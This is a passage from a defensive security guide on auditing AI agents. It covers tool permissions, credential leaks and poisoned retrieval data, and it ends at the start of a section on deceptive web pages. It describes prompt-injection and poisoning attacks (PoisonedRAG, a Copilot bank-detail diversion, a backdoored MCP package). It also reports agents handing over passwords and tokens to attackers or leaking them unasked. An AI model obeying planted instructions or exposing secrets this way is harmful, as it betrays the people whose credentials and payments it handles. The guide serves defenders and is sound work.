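The most common mistake may be recording what a tool is for instead of what its account can do. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. Permissions also build up over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more access as they gain features and keep it after those features are removed.

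An MCP server that runs on a user's own computer usually has all the user's file permissions, and approving a tool call doesn't narrow them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, catalogued 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and examined the capabilities of 4,806. They found that 787 of these (16.4%) had some access to files even though their category, such as memory or coding, wasn't file handling. That is only a rough sign of excess access, since a memory tool has good reason to save files.

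The researchers also tested tools more directly, by placing fake credentials outside the area that a tool should need and checking whether the tool could be made to return them. They confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, but they had selected likely candidates, so this count can't be used to estimate a rate for all servers. In one case, Anthropic's Git server accepted a file from outside the chosen repository, and a later call could return its contents. Neither call would look alarming in an inventory based on tool names.

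A map also goes out of date when somebody adds a tool. If the support agent gained a refund tool, it would have a fourth harmful action and 16 pairs instead of 12. Existing tools can change too. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may be able to write after an update. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner that can check a server's code before deployment and each time developers merge a change. The scanner can catch a new capability early, but the team still has to record which account the company connects to the server.

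Some limits on the map may be weaker than they look. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents, found that they tend to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. A guardrail model can make mistakes, like the agent, so it only makes an action less likely, whereas a read-only token removes the action from the map.

Finally, if an agent can call other agents, the map has to include their tools too. In a 2025 demonstration against Google's Antigravity coding tool, a poisoned web page led the coding agent to collect credentials and send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser. A map of only the coding agent's own tools would have missed this route. The map also has to mark the requests passed between agents as text an outsider may have influenced. It should include the tools of any agent that reads what the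 first one writes, even if neither calls the other.

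## Checking whether an agent's tools expose credentials

The support agent in the last section could reach passwords in old internal guides and keys left in code, though it needs neither to answer tickets. An attacker who steers the agent can make it search for them. A stolen key may then give the attacker access to systems the agent has no tools for, so a map of the agent's tools can leave out some of the systems at risk.

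### How a password leaves the company

After the agent reads the support ticket that tells it to look for passwords, the model generates a document search for login details. The search returns a three-year-old setup guide that includes a database password, and the guide enters the model's context. The model can now copy the password into its next output. If it does so in a reply to the ticket, the attacker gets the password by email.

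An attacker with a stolen login or an open control panel can also ask the agent for the password directly. The agent might also send the password out inside a web address or a code change, or use it without sending it anywhere. Zenity tried the email route on a customer-service agent that it built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, the agent monitored an inbox that customers write to, and the researchers used prompt injections to extract data through it.

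A filter on outgoing replies acts only at the last step, when the password is already in the agent's context. The program may also have saved the password in other places, such as a chat transcript or the agent's memory file. Even a failed attack can therefore leave a copy that anyone with access to those files can read.

Ending the agent's session doesn't stop an attacker who already has the key, because the service that issued the key will usually accept it from any computer until it expires or somebody revokes it.

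### Why search by meaning finds forgotten passwords

A keyword search finds a password only if the searcher guesses a word that appears near it. Many agents search by meaning instead. A model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It converts the query the same way, and the tool returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A query about logging in to the billing system could therefore return a note that reads "Ledger box: admin, Maple-77", even though they share no important words.

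This kind of search doesn't have to break any file permissions. *Unpacking the Microsoft 365 Copilot Attack Surface*, from the security company Guardz, explains that Copilot works with the signed-in user's permissions across SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange mail and Teams. But those permissions are often wider than anyone intended. An employee may share a folder with the whole company to get one file to one colleague. This does little harm as long as nobody else knows the folder exists, but a search tool lets anyone in the company find it.

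An index that a service account builds can be worse, unless the search tool checks each result against the permissions of the person asking.

An attacker may not need an employee's account to benefit from such a search. Zenity Labs describes an attack in which an outsider takes full control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a compromised account. The demonstration planted false bank details rather than stealing passwords, but an attacker with that much control could also use Copilot's search.

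### Three places to look for keys

| Target | Where it is | How it gets out | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the data behind tools | Documents, code, mail, chat, notes | A search or reading tool returns it | The owner of the system it opens, who may be hard to identify |
| The agent's own keys | Configuration files, environment variables, sometimes the context itself | A file or shell tool reads it, or the model repeats it | The team that runs the agent |
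| Tokens held by tool servers | A server that may belong to another company | A bug or break-in at the server | The user who granted the access, or the service that issued the token |

A company can remove credentials from its documents and still leave the agent's own keys exposed. According to the ATLAS entry on agent configuration, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, developers often store keys in less protected places for convenience, although secure vaults are available. AI CERTs, a certification company, cites a count of 24,008 unique tokens exposed in MCP configuration files.

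Tool servers are the hardest of the three to check, because the company may have no access to the machine. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers in the second half of 2025 harvested tokens from third-party online services and used them to quietly copy data on a large scale. The finding concerns online services in general, but a tool server that holds tokens for many customers is also an attractive target, because stolen tokens could expose those customers' data. Its operator should therefore be able to tell customers which tokens it keeps, what they permit and how to cancel them.

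### Keys stolen from agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost one of its agents' keys to an attacker in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal rented server and had intended to put them behind a Google login. The app, which METR (2026) describes as "vibe-coded" (its author let an AI write the code), had a flaw that silently switched off the login and left the system open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents.

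The attacker prompted an agent directly to reveal its API key, without needing to hide an instruction in a document. They then added an SSH key (a login credential for the server) to get back in later. Over three weeks, they used the stolen API key to run publicly available models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR says it took so long to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and because its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR also received no bill, since it wasn't paying, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that key.

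The damage could have been much worse, but the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and the key worked only for public models. METR's investigation, which its security consultant Calif validated, found no compromise beyond that key.

METR's mistake was common. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. MITRE (2026) reports that the researcher could read the credentials of connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also gained full control of the agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) by typing requests into the chat window.

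Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, tested what OpenClaw agents do with the secrets they hold. The worst result in *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) came from an agent running dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual guardrails. The testers told the agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website. In the email address field, it entered its whole store of credentials, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, though nobody had asked for them.

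Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat, but they didn't do so reliably. One running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the testers had told to act as a helpdesk administrator, retrieved a Wi-Fi password from a Mac and sent it out through Telegram. Another, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, disclosed a login token after the testers divided the theft into steps that each looked fairly harmless. In a separate test, an agent handed over a token for a Gmail account and only then warned the user to revoke it.

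The Sonnet 4.6 test assumed that an attacker had already taken over the owner's Telegram account and that the owner had given the agent full access to the computer. So it shows what an agent may give to someone who appears to be its owner, which is a harder case than a planted instruction. Kirk and Daly describe individual results rather than success rates, and Okta sells the kind of access control they recommend. Even so, the tests are good evidence that a company can't rely on the model to protect a secret it can read.

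### Attacks through coding tools, and thieves with agents of their own

Coding agents are also vulnerable through the instruction and configuration files that developers download with a project. Google Cloud warns that an agent may follow instructions in such a file before starting its task, even if the developer has never reviewed them. Other files determine which tools the agent connects to and what it is allowed to do. Someone who can edit the project may therefore be able to change how every colleague's agent behaves.

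Malware has already planted configuration files to push AI assistants into running attackers' scripts, according to a Google finding reported by the trade publication SecurityBrief. Check Point Research has also shown that a project's settings files could expose the API tokens of developers who used Claude Code.

Some malware uses the victim's own AI tools to search for secrets. Google Cloud describes one example, QUIETVAULT, which steals tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. It then prompts any AI command-line tools on the infected machine to find other secrets, and uploads the results to a public GitHub repository. The attackers who compromised the Nx software package in August 2025 also used local AI tools to look for secrets. With this method, attackers don't have to write code that recognises every kind of secret, because the AI tool can interpret a file's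 contents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, has also reported thefts by agents that the attackers supplied, rather than from or through a victim's agent. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one such theft by a group that had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The group built cooperating agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents scanned for credentials, fixed their own technical problems and changed their internet addresses without an operator. They took thousands of credentials in under six hours.

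Google also found a server running Recon, a system attackers used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the secrets included keys for cloud and AI services, and that a live dashboard organised and validated them. The figure is evidence of how many secrets attackers hold, but not of how many they stole from AI agents.

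Restricting a company's own agents would have done little against the six-hour campaign, because the attackers used their own. Removing stray passwords and making keys expire sooner helps whether attackers use the company's agents or their own.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose a password while doing the job it was given. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports cases from NordLayer, a company that sells network security. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer, where developers often keep keys, and leaked live passwords. The article also describes an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for HR data. An attacker in the same position would only have had to collect what the assistant had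 already read. NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories, and a few cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show why the check should cover routine work as well as attacks.

Apiiro, another security company, published firmer numbers in November 2026. Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most shell commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can save the exact command in a settings file, including any password typed into it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories, as iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports. About 1% of them (1,122) contained at least one real secret. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database.

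Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed out that the program tells Git (the tool that tracks code changes) to ignore the file, so someone must have added the exposed copies by hand. Often the agent itself added them. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the relevant change in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The instruction to ignore the file is stored in the developer's personal settings, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine.

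Exposed credentials were a problem before agents. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of changes written with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes, but GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the whole gap.

### Scanning what the agent can read

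The first check is to run a secret scanner over every store the agent's tools can read, including mail, chat and shared documents as well as code. The team should also scan the agent's settings, memory files and saved transcripts, and revoke any working secret it finds.

Scanners miss many exposed credentials. Of the 1,122 settings files in which Apiiro found a secret, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but only 300 were flagged by both. Using the two together would have caught 907 files, or 81%, and missed 215. Scanners mostly look for the format of a key, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string, so they can miss a password that somebody chose and typed into a command, because it looks like any other word.

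Search by meaning may still find such a password, because the surrounding text explains what it opens. The team can therefore run a second check with the agent's own search tool, using a test account with ordinary permissions to ask how to log in to each important system, and examine the results. Anything the search finds enters the agent's context and perhaps the logs, so the team should run this test in a session whose records it can delete, and replace any live password it finds.

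For the agent's own keys, the team lists the files and environment variables that hold them, then tries to read each one with every tool. Testing one tool isn't enough because tools may run under different restrictions, as they did in the attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action. An agent can help make the list. In one of Okta's tests, an agent correctly identified the model keys in its configuration and the permissions attached to its logins. The team should check the list independently, since the agent might leave something out.

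Companies can also stop some secrets from entering their code. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the settings file to each project's ignore list, then rejecting any upload that contains a file of that name. The rejection rule checks only new files, so it won't catch changes to a copy already in the project. A rule for a whole group applies only to projects created afterwards. GitLab also offers a separate check of each upload's content, which covers files with other names but catches only secrets it recognises.

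### Narrow tokens that expire quickly

Scanning won't find everything, so the next step is to limit what a thief could do with each key. The support agent's repository reader has a token that gives access to all the company's code. If the agent only needs to look up known bugs in one product, the company could replace that token with one that can read a single repository and expires after an hour. To reduce credential harvesting, MITRE's report on OpenClaw recommends limits like these on the permissions of tools, privileged agents and agents that act for one user.

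Many services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. The application often receives a short-lived access token for using the service and a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. The access token's short life gives little protection if the agent can also read the refresh token. In Okta's Gmail test, the agent disclosed the refresh token.

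An expiry time also doesn't stop an attacker who still controls the agent or its machine from taking the next key. METR's attacker had added an SSH key to the researcher's server, so even if the API key had expired every hour, the attacker might have been able to return for each new one until METR shut the server down. An hour may also be long enough for an attacker whose tools use a key as soon as they find it.

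### A broker that keeps the key

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys and makes authenticated calls for the agent. When the model generates a call, for example to add a note to a ticket, the broker checks it against the rules for that agent, attaches the key, sends the request and returns the result without the key. Kirk and Daly write that "agents can't expose secrets they were never given." The key is never in the model's context, so no instruction can get the model to repeat it.

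For this to work, the broker has to run where the agent's file and shell tools can't read its memory or settings. It should tie each key to one destination, since otherwise an attacker could make the broker send an authenticated request to the attacker's server and read the key there. It also has to remove keys from error messages, because some services include details of the failed request in them.

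A password manager isn't necessarily a broker. If the agent can retrieve a secret from it, and not just have the secret used on its behalf, the secret can end up in the agent's context. Kirk and Daly rightly consider Apple's Keychain and 1Password much safer than OpenClaw's unencrypted configuration file, but the Wi-Fi password in their helpdesk test came from the Keychain, because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items.

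A broker doesn't prevent misuse of the access it provides. If it accepts any change to the customer database, a planted instruction can still lead the agent to delete every record, and the broker will supply the key. GitGuardian makes the same point about the GitLost incident, in which a prompt injection started the attack but the agent's excessive access determined what the attacker could reach. The broker's rules therefore need to be as narrow as the permissions on a well-scoped token. With a broker, the attacker has to keep working through the agent instead of leaving with a key, so the broker can log and block each call.

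The broker also keeps many keys in one place, so a break-in there would be serious. It doesn't protect passwords in old documents, because the search tool returns those as ordinary text.

### Decoys and spending alerts

A decoy credential is a fake key that no person or program has a reason to use. The team puts it where a thief might look, such as in an old setup guide, and sets up an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to log in with it. Using a different decoy in each place lets the team tell which one leaked. Attackers who test every credential they steal, as the operators of the Recon server apparently did, would probably trigger the alarm.

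The alarm goes off only after the theft, and it doesn't go off at all if the thief recognises the decoy or uses a real key first. The program around the agent can give an earlier warning by searching each tool result for the decoy's text and stopping the session when it appears. This will cause some false alarms, since an agent may retrieve the old guide for an innocent reason, but even those show that an ordinary request can bring a password into the context.

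Unusual spending is another sign. After the March theft, METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* advises companies to watch for odd patterns in API use and to review automated requests for higher usage limits. Spending alerts work best when normal use is steady, and METR's wasn't. A thief who copies one database may also spend too little to trigger them.

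### What to revoke first

After a leak, the order of work matters, because a new key is no use if the attacker can steal it the same way. A sensible order is:

1. Revoke the leaked credential at the service that issued it, without waiting to learn how it got out. If several leaked, start with administrator keys and refresh tokens, which can create further access.
2. Stop the agent and close the route the attacker used. Keep a copy of the machine for the investigation.
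3. Remove any access that the attacker added, such as new accounts or login keys.
4. Replace every other credential that the agent could reach, then issue new keys.
5. Check each service's logs for what the attacker did with the old ones.
6. Delete the secret from documents, transcripts, memory files and the history of the code.

METR first had to trace the unexplained usage to the researcher's server. It then revoked the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, replaced all the credentials on it, and alerted the AI company whose models the attacker had used. If METR had changed only the API key, the attacker could have used the SSH key to return to the server and look for the new API key.

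GitLab's *Secrets schützen* (2026) likewise advises resetting an exposed credential and checking the access logs for misuse. Deleting the file, which is many people's first impulse, doesn't disable the credential, and earlier versions may survive. Apiiro found hundreds of secrets in the history of projects whose current files no longer contained them.

Revoking a key can interrupt legitimate work, so teams may be tempted to wait until they know what depends on it. They can shorten that delay by recording each key's owner and uses when they map the agent's tools. Some services let existing sessions continue after a password change, so the team has to end those separately.

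## Checking whether trusted tools return poisoned data

A thief without any of a company's passwords might try to steal its money by changing which bank account its support agent tells customers to pay. The agent's search tool could work as its developer intended and still return a false account number, because somebody put the number in a document that the tool searches.

### From a false record to a harmful action

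To poison an agent's data, an attacker has to find a source that the agent consults and then write to it. Finding one may be easy, since a support agent often links to the help articles and past tickets it used. At the support company, any customer could write to a source by attaching a file to a ticket, because the company indexes attachments. MITRE warns that images, screenshots and invoices can also carry planted text if a program extracts their words for the agent to read.

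The entry has no effect until a tool retrieves it, so the attacker words it to match a question people often ask, and waits. The wait could last months, and by then the company may have closed the ticket and forgotten about it.

When somebody asks the question, the tool puts the entry in the agent's context. The entry may change the agent's answer and lead a customer to pay the wrong account. It may also change the next tool call. For example, the agent might copy the false account number into the customer database, where it would look like the company's own record and other agents could retrieve it.

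### False facts and hidden instructions

A poisoned entry can contain an instruction, such as an order to forward a customer's details, or a false statement. An instruction works only if the model obeys text it should have treated as data, but a false statement can mislead even a model that never does this, because agents retrieve documents to rely on what they state.

Some defences against prompt injection therefore don't help with false facts. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results won't correct a wrong account number, and a filter that looks for commands will find none in a plausible sentence about billing. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* found in its compliance tests that GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to falsified data than to attempts to override its instructions.

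Hidden instructions can make an agent do things that a false fact can't, such as search for an unrelated file. They can also take effect only at a later request. MITRE notes that this delay may get around controls that restrict tools just for the turn in which untrusted text arrives.

### Why one entry can outrank many

Search by meaning, which can turn up forgotten passwords, also gives an attacker a way to push a false entry to the top. The tool scores each stored text by how close its vector is to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors:

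similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

Here q is the question's vector and t is the text's, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tool returns the k texts with the highest scores, known as the top k results, and the model receives only those.

A text on a single subject tends to score higher for a question on that subject than a text that covers several. Suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns payments and one for staff holidays. A question about payments would be (1, 0). A handbook that covers both subjects equally would be (1, 1) and score 1/√2, or about 0.71. An attacker's entry that covers only payments would be (1, 0) and score 1, the maximum. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings. Many companies also split long documents into passages before indexing them, which reduces the handbook's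 disadvantage. But an attacker can still match the wording of one question more closely than someone writing a general guide.

Now suppose a customer asks the support agent which account to use for an invoice, and k is 5. With invented scores, the search might rank the documents like this:

| Rank | Document | Similarity | Account number in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attachment from an outsider | 0.93 | False |
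| 2 | Billing FAQ | 0.84 | Correct |
| 3 | Guide to reading an invoice | 0.81 | Correct |
| 4 | Refund policy | 0.77 | None |
| 5 | Finance handbook | 0.74 | Correct |
| 6 | Year-end notice to customers | 0.71 | Correct |

The model receives only the first five documents, which don't include the year-end notice. Another 500 company documents with the correct number wouldn't change the result if they all scored below 0.74, because the search doesn't count how many documents agree. The score also doesn't indicate who wrote a document or whether it is true.

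With three correct numbers and one false one in its context, the model may well give the right answer or point out the conflict. The attacker can make a wrong answer more likely by attaching two more files that score 0.92 and 0.91, so that the top five contain three false numbers and two correct ones. Attaching four extra files instead of two, all scoring above 0.84, would push every legitimate document out of the results.

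### Poisoning a database of millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on a much larger scale in *PoisonedRAG*. They picked a set of questions, chose a false answer to each, and wrote texts to make a model give that answer. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. Each text had to rank among the top k results for its question (the retrieval condition) and make the model give the false answer when it had only that text to go on (the generation condition). A text that merely repeats the question may rank well without changing the answer, so they wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

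In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't read the database or query either the search model or the language model. Five malicious texts per question, in a database of 2,681,468 legitimate texts, still produced the false answer to 97% of the questions. None of the five other attacks tested for comparison reached 70%. The defences the researchers tested, including paraphrasing and a check for statistically unusual text, were not enough to stop the attack.

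The 97% is a poor estimate for a current agent. The models in the study included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now old, and the figure doesn't account for a limitation of the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the results contain more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. By that rule, the single attachment in the example above would fail and three would succeed. The same paper proposes a successor, CorruptRAG, which can present a falsehood as general knowledge so that it also changes the answers to related questions.

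A better model helps most when the results disagree, because it can notice the conflict and ask about it. It has little to check the results against when all five agree on a private fact, such as a company's account number, that it couldn't have learned in training.

### Wrong bank details with a genuine citation

In August 2024, Zenity's researchers showed how a poisoned search result could divert a payment. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), the attacker only has to send the victim an email, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details, Copilot searches the victim's mail and files, which brings the attacker's email into its context. Instructions in the email then lead Copilot to give the attacker's account number while still citing the genuine file.

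The citation makes this more dangerous than an ordinary wrong answer. A cautious user who checked that the file exists and that the finance department wrote it would be reassured. Only a user who opened the file and compared the numbers would discover the fraud. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* classes this as citation manipulation, which includes attaching a correct citation to wrong data.

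The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, but not the exact words. Zenity Labs notes that Microsoft's suggested prompts, such as a request to summarise the user's email, make this guess easy. A Teams message or a calendar invitation could carry the instructions too.

Zenity's researchers counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and found that none of them prevented the attack as of 11 August 2024. Microsoft was working with them on fixes at the time, so the same email may not work today. Zenity reported no real victims. Still, many companies give an assistant access to an inbox that any stranger can email.

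### When the tool itself is malicious

Copilot's search tool was legitimate, and the attacker supplied only some of the text it returned. In tool poisoning, the tool itself is malicious. Each of the three forms of tool poisoning in ATLAS needs a different check.

A poisoned tool definition contains instructions in the description, the list of arguments or other text that the model receives before it calls any tool. MITRE warns that the model may receive a fuller definition than the user interface displays. A reviewer should therefore read the text that the program sends to the model, keep an approved copy, and block the tool if its definition changes.

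A poisoned implementation hides harmful behavior in the tool's code. The team can check for this by comparing what the agent requested with what the tool did. For an email tool, the team can send a test message and check the mail service's own record for extra recipients.

A poisoned runtime response looks most like poisoned data, because the tool adds instructions, false data or an invented error message to an otherwise normal result. A team can detect the change by comparing the response with the source record, but if another company runs the tool, the team may need that company's help to see the record.

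In the Postmark case, the malicious code was in the implementation of postmark-mcp, a package on the npm registry. Its developer had copied the code of the genuine Postmark server and published it under the same name. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer. The tool still sent the emails successfully, so the agent had no sign that they were being copied.

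Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but postmark-mcp seems to have taken much less time. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. A team that stayed on an early version it had reviewed would have avoided the backdoor, but automatic updates would have installed it. Checking the publisher might have kept teams from installing the package at all, since it didn't come from Postmark.

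Nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen emails. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% led to active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi presents this as a guess, and it sells a product that screens such packages. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm.

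### Why scanners are a weak check on tools

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how well scanners detect malicious code in agent tools. They first listed 13 harmful behaviours. Five violate confidentiality, for example by stealing files or credentials. Four violate integrity, for example by deleting data or inserting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base. The other four reduce availability, for example by encrypting files or tying up the processor.

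The researchers then had coding models write tools with these behaviours. An automatic verifier ran each tool in a controlled environment with dummy data, checked that the harm occurred, and rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. The models' safety training didn't stop them from writing the tools, and the commercial models produced each working tool for about one to three cents. The final collection contained 1,300 purely malicious tools and 5,727 real tools from public directories with malicious code added.

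Inserting false records matters most here, because a malicious tool can use it to poison what honest tools later retrieve. The table gives the share of record-inserting tools that each scanner missed. The last column gives the share of 1,147 honest code repositories that each scanner wrongly flagged, calculated from the study's results for each category of tool.

| Scanner | Purely malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
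|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 10% | 3% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 58% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 75% | 77% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| All six combined | 10% | 3% | 66% |

Bandit missed few of the malicious tools, but it also flagged most of the benign repositories, so its alarms are weak evidence that a tool is malicious. Hu and colleagues report that the combined scanner had an overall accuracy of 81.4% across all 13 behaviours. Because 86% of the samples were malicious, a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate, at 86%.

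In these tests, a tool counted as poisoning data if it inserted a row into a small database, which many legitimate tools also do. This makes poisoning harder to detect, because the code is suspicious only if the tool has no reason to write there. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a tool's code with its stated purpose. They also cite another study that found few malicious tools in the wild, and their own collection can't be used to estimate how many are circulating.

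A clean scan is therefore a poor reason to approve a tool. Running the tool under an account that can't write to the agent's memory or knowledge base is safer because, according to Hu and colleagues, an installed tool otherwise inherits the agent's access to those files. This may break tools that have good reasons to save notes, so the team would have to give those tools a separate place to write.

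### Checking what gets in and what comes back

The team can check whether outsiders can write to each source by trying it from an account with no special rights, such as a customer login or an outside email address. As a harmless marker, the team can invent a product, say the Larkspur adapter, and give it a different colour in each source, such as green in a ticket attachment, blue in a bug report and red in an email. After the indexes have updated, somebody asks the agent what colour the adapter is. Any answer other than "I don't know" means that an outsider can put facts into the agent's answers, and the colour identifies the source. The team should do this on a test copy so that the agent doesn't tell customers about a product that doesn't exist.

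The marker test is easy for the planted text to pass, because no honest document mentions the product. To find out what happens when documents compete, the team lists the questions whose answers can move money, grant access or change records. It runs each one through the agent's own search tool and looks at the author, date and origin of the top k results. Some results deserve a closer look:

- an outsider's text that ranks above the official document;
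- several nearly identical texts;
- a text that repeats the question almost word for word;
- a new document that contradicts older ones.

All of these can have innocent explanations. A customer may paste the same question into three tickets, and a document that contradicts older ones may be a genuine update. Somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether the data has been poisoned.

These checks require a record of both the passages each search returned and the agent's final answer. Not every product provides such a record. Zenity Labs criticised Microsoft in 2024 because customers couldn't properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product.

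### Labels, separate indexes and second sources

A provenance label records who wrote a text, how it arrived, when it last changed and who approved it. The program has to store the label outside the text, since an attacker can write "approved by Finance" in an attachment. Zenity Labs also describes entries with false details about their origin, which a model may mistake for a separate document. The program should also enforce the label, because the model may ignore a label it is only shown. For example, when a question concerns bank accounts, the program could give the model only documents that the finance department has approved.

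Labels can also be wrong. An attacker with a stolen employee login can create documents that carry a staff label, and an honest employee can cause the same problem by pasting a customer's text into an internal guide. An agent's summaries can mix trusted and untrusted material, so the safest rule is to give each summary the label of its least trusted source. This will exclude some accurate summaries from sensitive answers.

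Separate indexes are simpler to enforce. If the support company kept customers' attachments in a separate index and didn't search it for billing questions, the top five results in the earlier example would be the FAQ, the invoice guide, the refund policy, the handbook and the year-end notice. Four of them contain the correct account number, and none contains a false one.

An agent that never searched customers' tickets would give worse technical help, because customers are often the first to describe a new bug or find a way around it. Its billing help would hardly change. The company could therefore search the outside index for technical questions only, and limit how many of the k results can come from it. A limit of one result per author would be weaker, because an attacker can open several accounts.

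Quarantine keeps new external material out of the index until somebody reviews it or a set time has passed. A 24-hour hold gives staff a chance to notice a suspicious batch of attachments, but during a service outage it would also keep out the first day's reports when the agent needs them. If nobody checks the material during the hold, poisoned data will still enter the index when it ends. Quarantine therefore makes most sense for sources that feed payment or access decisions, where a day's delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

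Before a payment, the agent's answer should match a second source that the attacker couldn't have changed in the same way. Another document from the same index isn't enough, since an attacker who can plant one file can plant several that agree. A record in the finance system that only a few employees can edit is much better. If a supplier appears to have changed banks, somebody should confirm it by calling a number already on file, not one given in the message announcing the change. The payment may have to wait until the supplier answers.

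Automatic fact checks can miss poisoned data. MITRE's list of guardrails includes a groundedness check, which compares a model's answer with trusted source material. If the check used the documents the agent had retrieved as its source material, the false account number would pass because the attachment supports it.

### Removing poisoned data

Deleting a poisoned file may not stop the agent from reading its text, because the index usually holds its own copy. The agent may also have saved the false fact in its memory, included it in a summary or written it to a database. Before deleting anything, the team should keep a copy as evidence and move the original to a place no tool can search. It should then look for copies in every store the agent reads or writes. Searching for the exact text will miss paraphrases, so the team should also search for the false fact, such as the account number.

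An agent's memory is hard to correct one entry at a time, since a false belief may have influenced later notes. MITRE recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping known-good earlier versions. The team can then restore the last version from before the poisoning. This also erases anything legitimate the agent has learned since, but saving versions often keeps the loss small. To detect new poisoning attempts, MITRE suggests watching for unusually frequent updates and for an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own memory.

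A malicious tool takes more work to clean up after, because its records remain after somebody uninstalls it. Each record needs a label naming the tool that wrote it, or the team won't know which ones to remove. Removing a package from a public registry also doesn't affect installed copies. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted them, but existing installations could keep copying emails. Koi advised users to uninstall it, search their mail logs for the hidden recipient and replace any credentials sent by email.

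The team also has to deal with the answers the agent has already given. The search records should show in which conversations the agent retrieved the poisoned entry and which tool calls followed. Customers who received the false account number need a warning quickly, because a bank may be able to stop a recent transfer but not an old one.

Finally, the team closes the route the attacker used, rebuilds the affected indexes and asks the original question again, in several wordings and from a new session. If the false answer comes back, a copy of the poisoned data remains somewhere.

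## Checking how a browsing agent handles deceptive pages

A company can't clean up the malicious websites its agents may visit, because whoever runs a site controls its buttons, hidden text and background code. MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Agent Clickbait* covers attacks through such pages. To check how an agent handles them, a team first needs to know what the agent receives when it opens a page, which often differs from what a person sees.

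### What the agent receives

A browser builds a page from source code, mostly HTML. Style rules, written in CSS, set the position and size of each element and can make it invisible. A person sees only the finished picture. A browsing agent may get a screenshot of it, or text extracted from the source. Many agents also use the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. It lists the buttons, links and fields with their labels.

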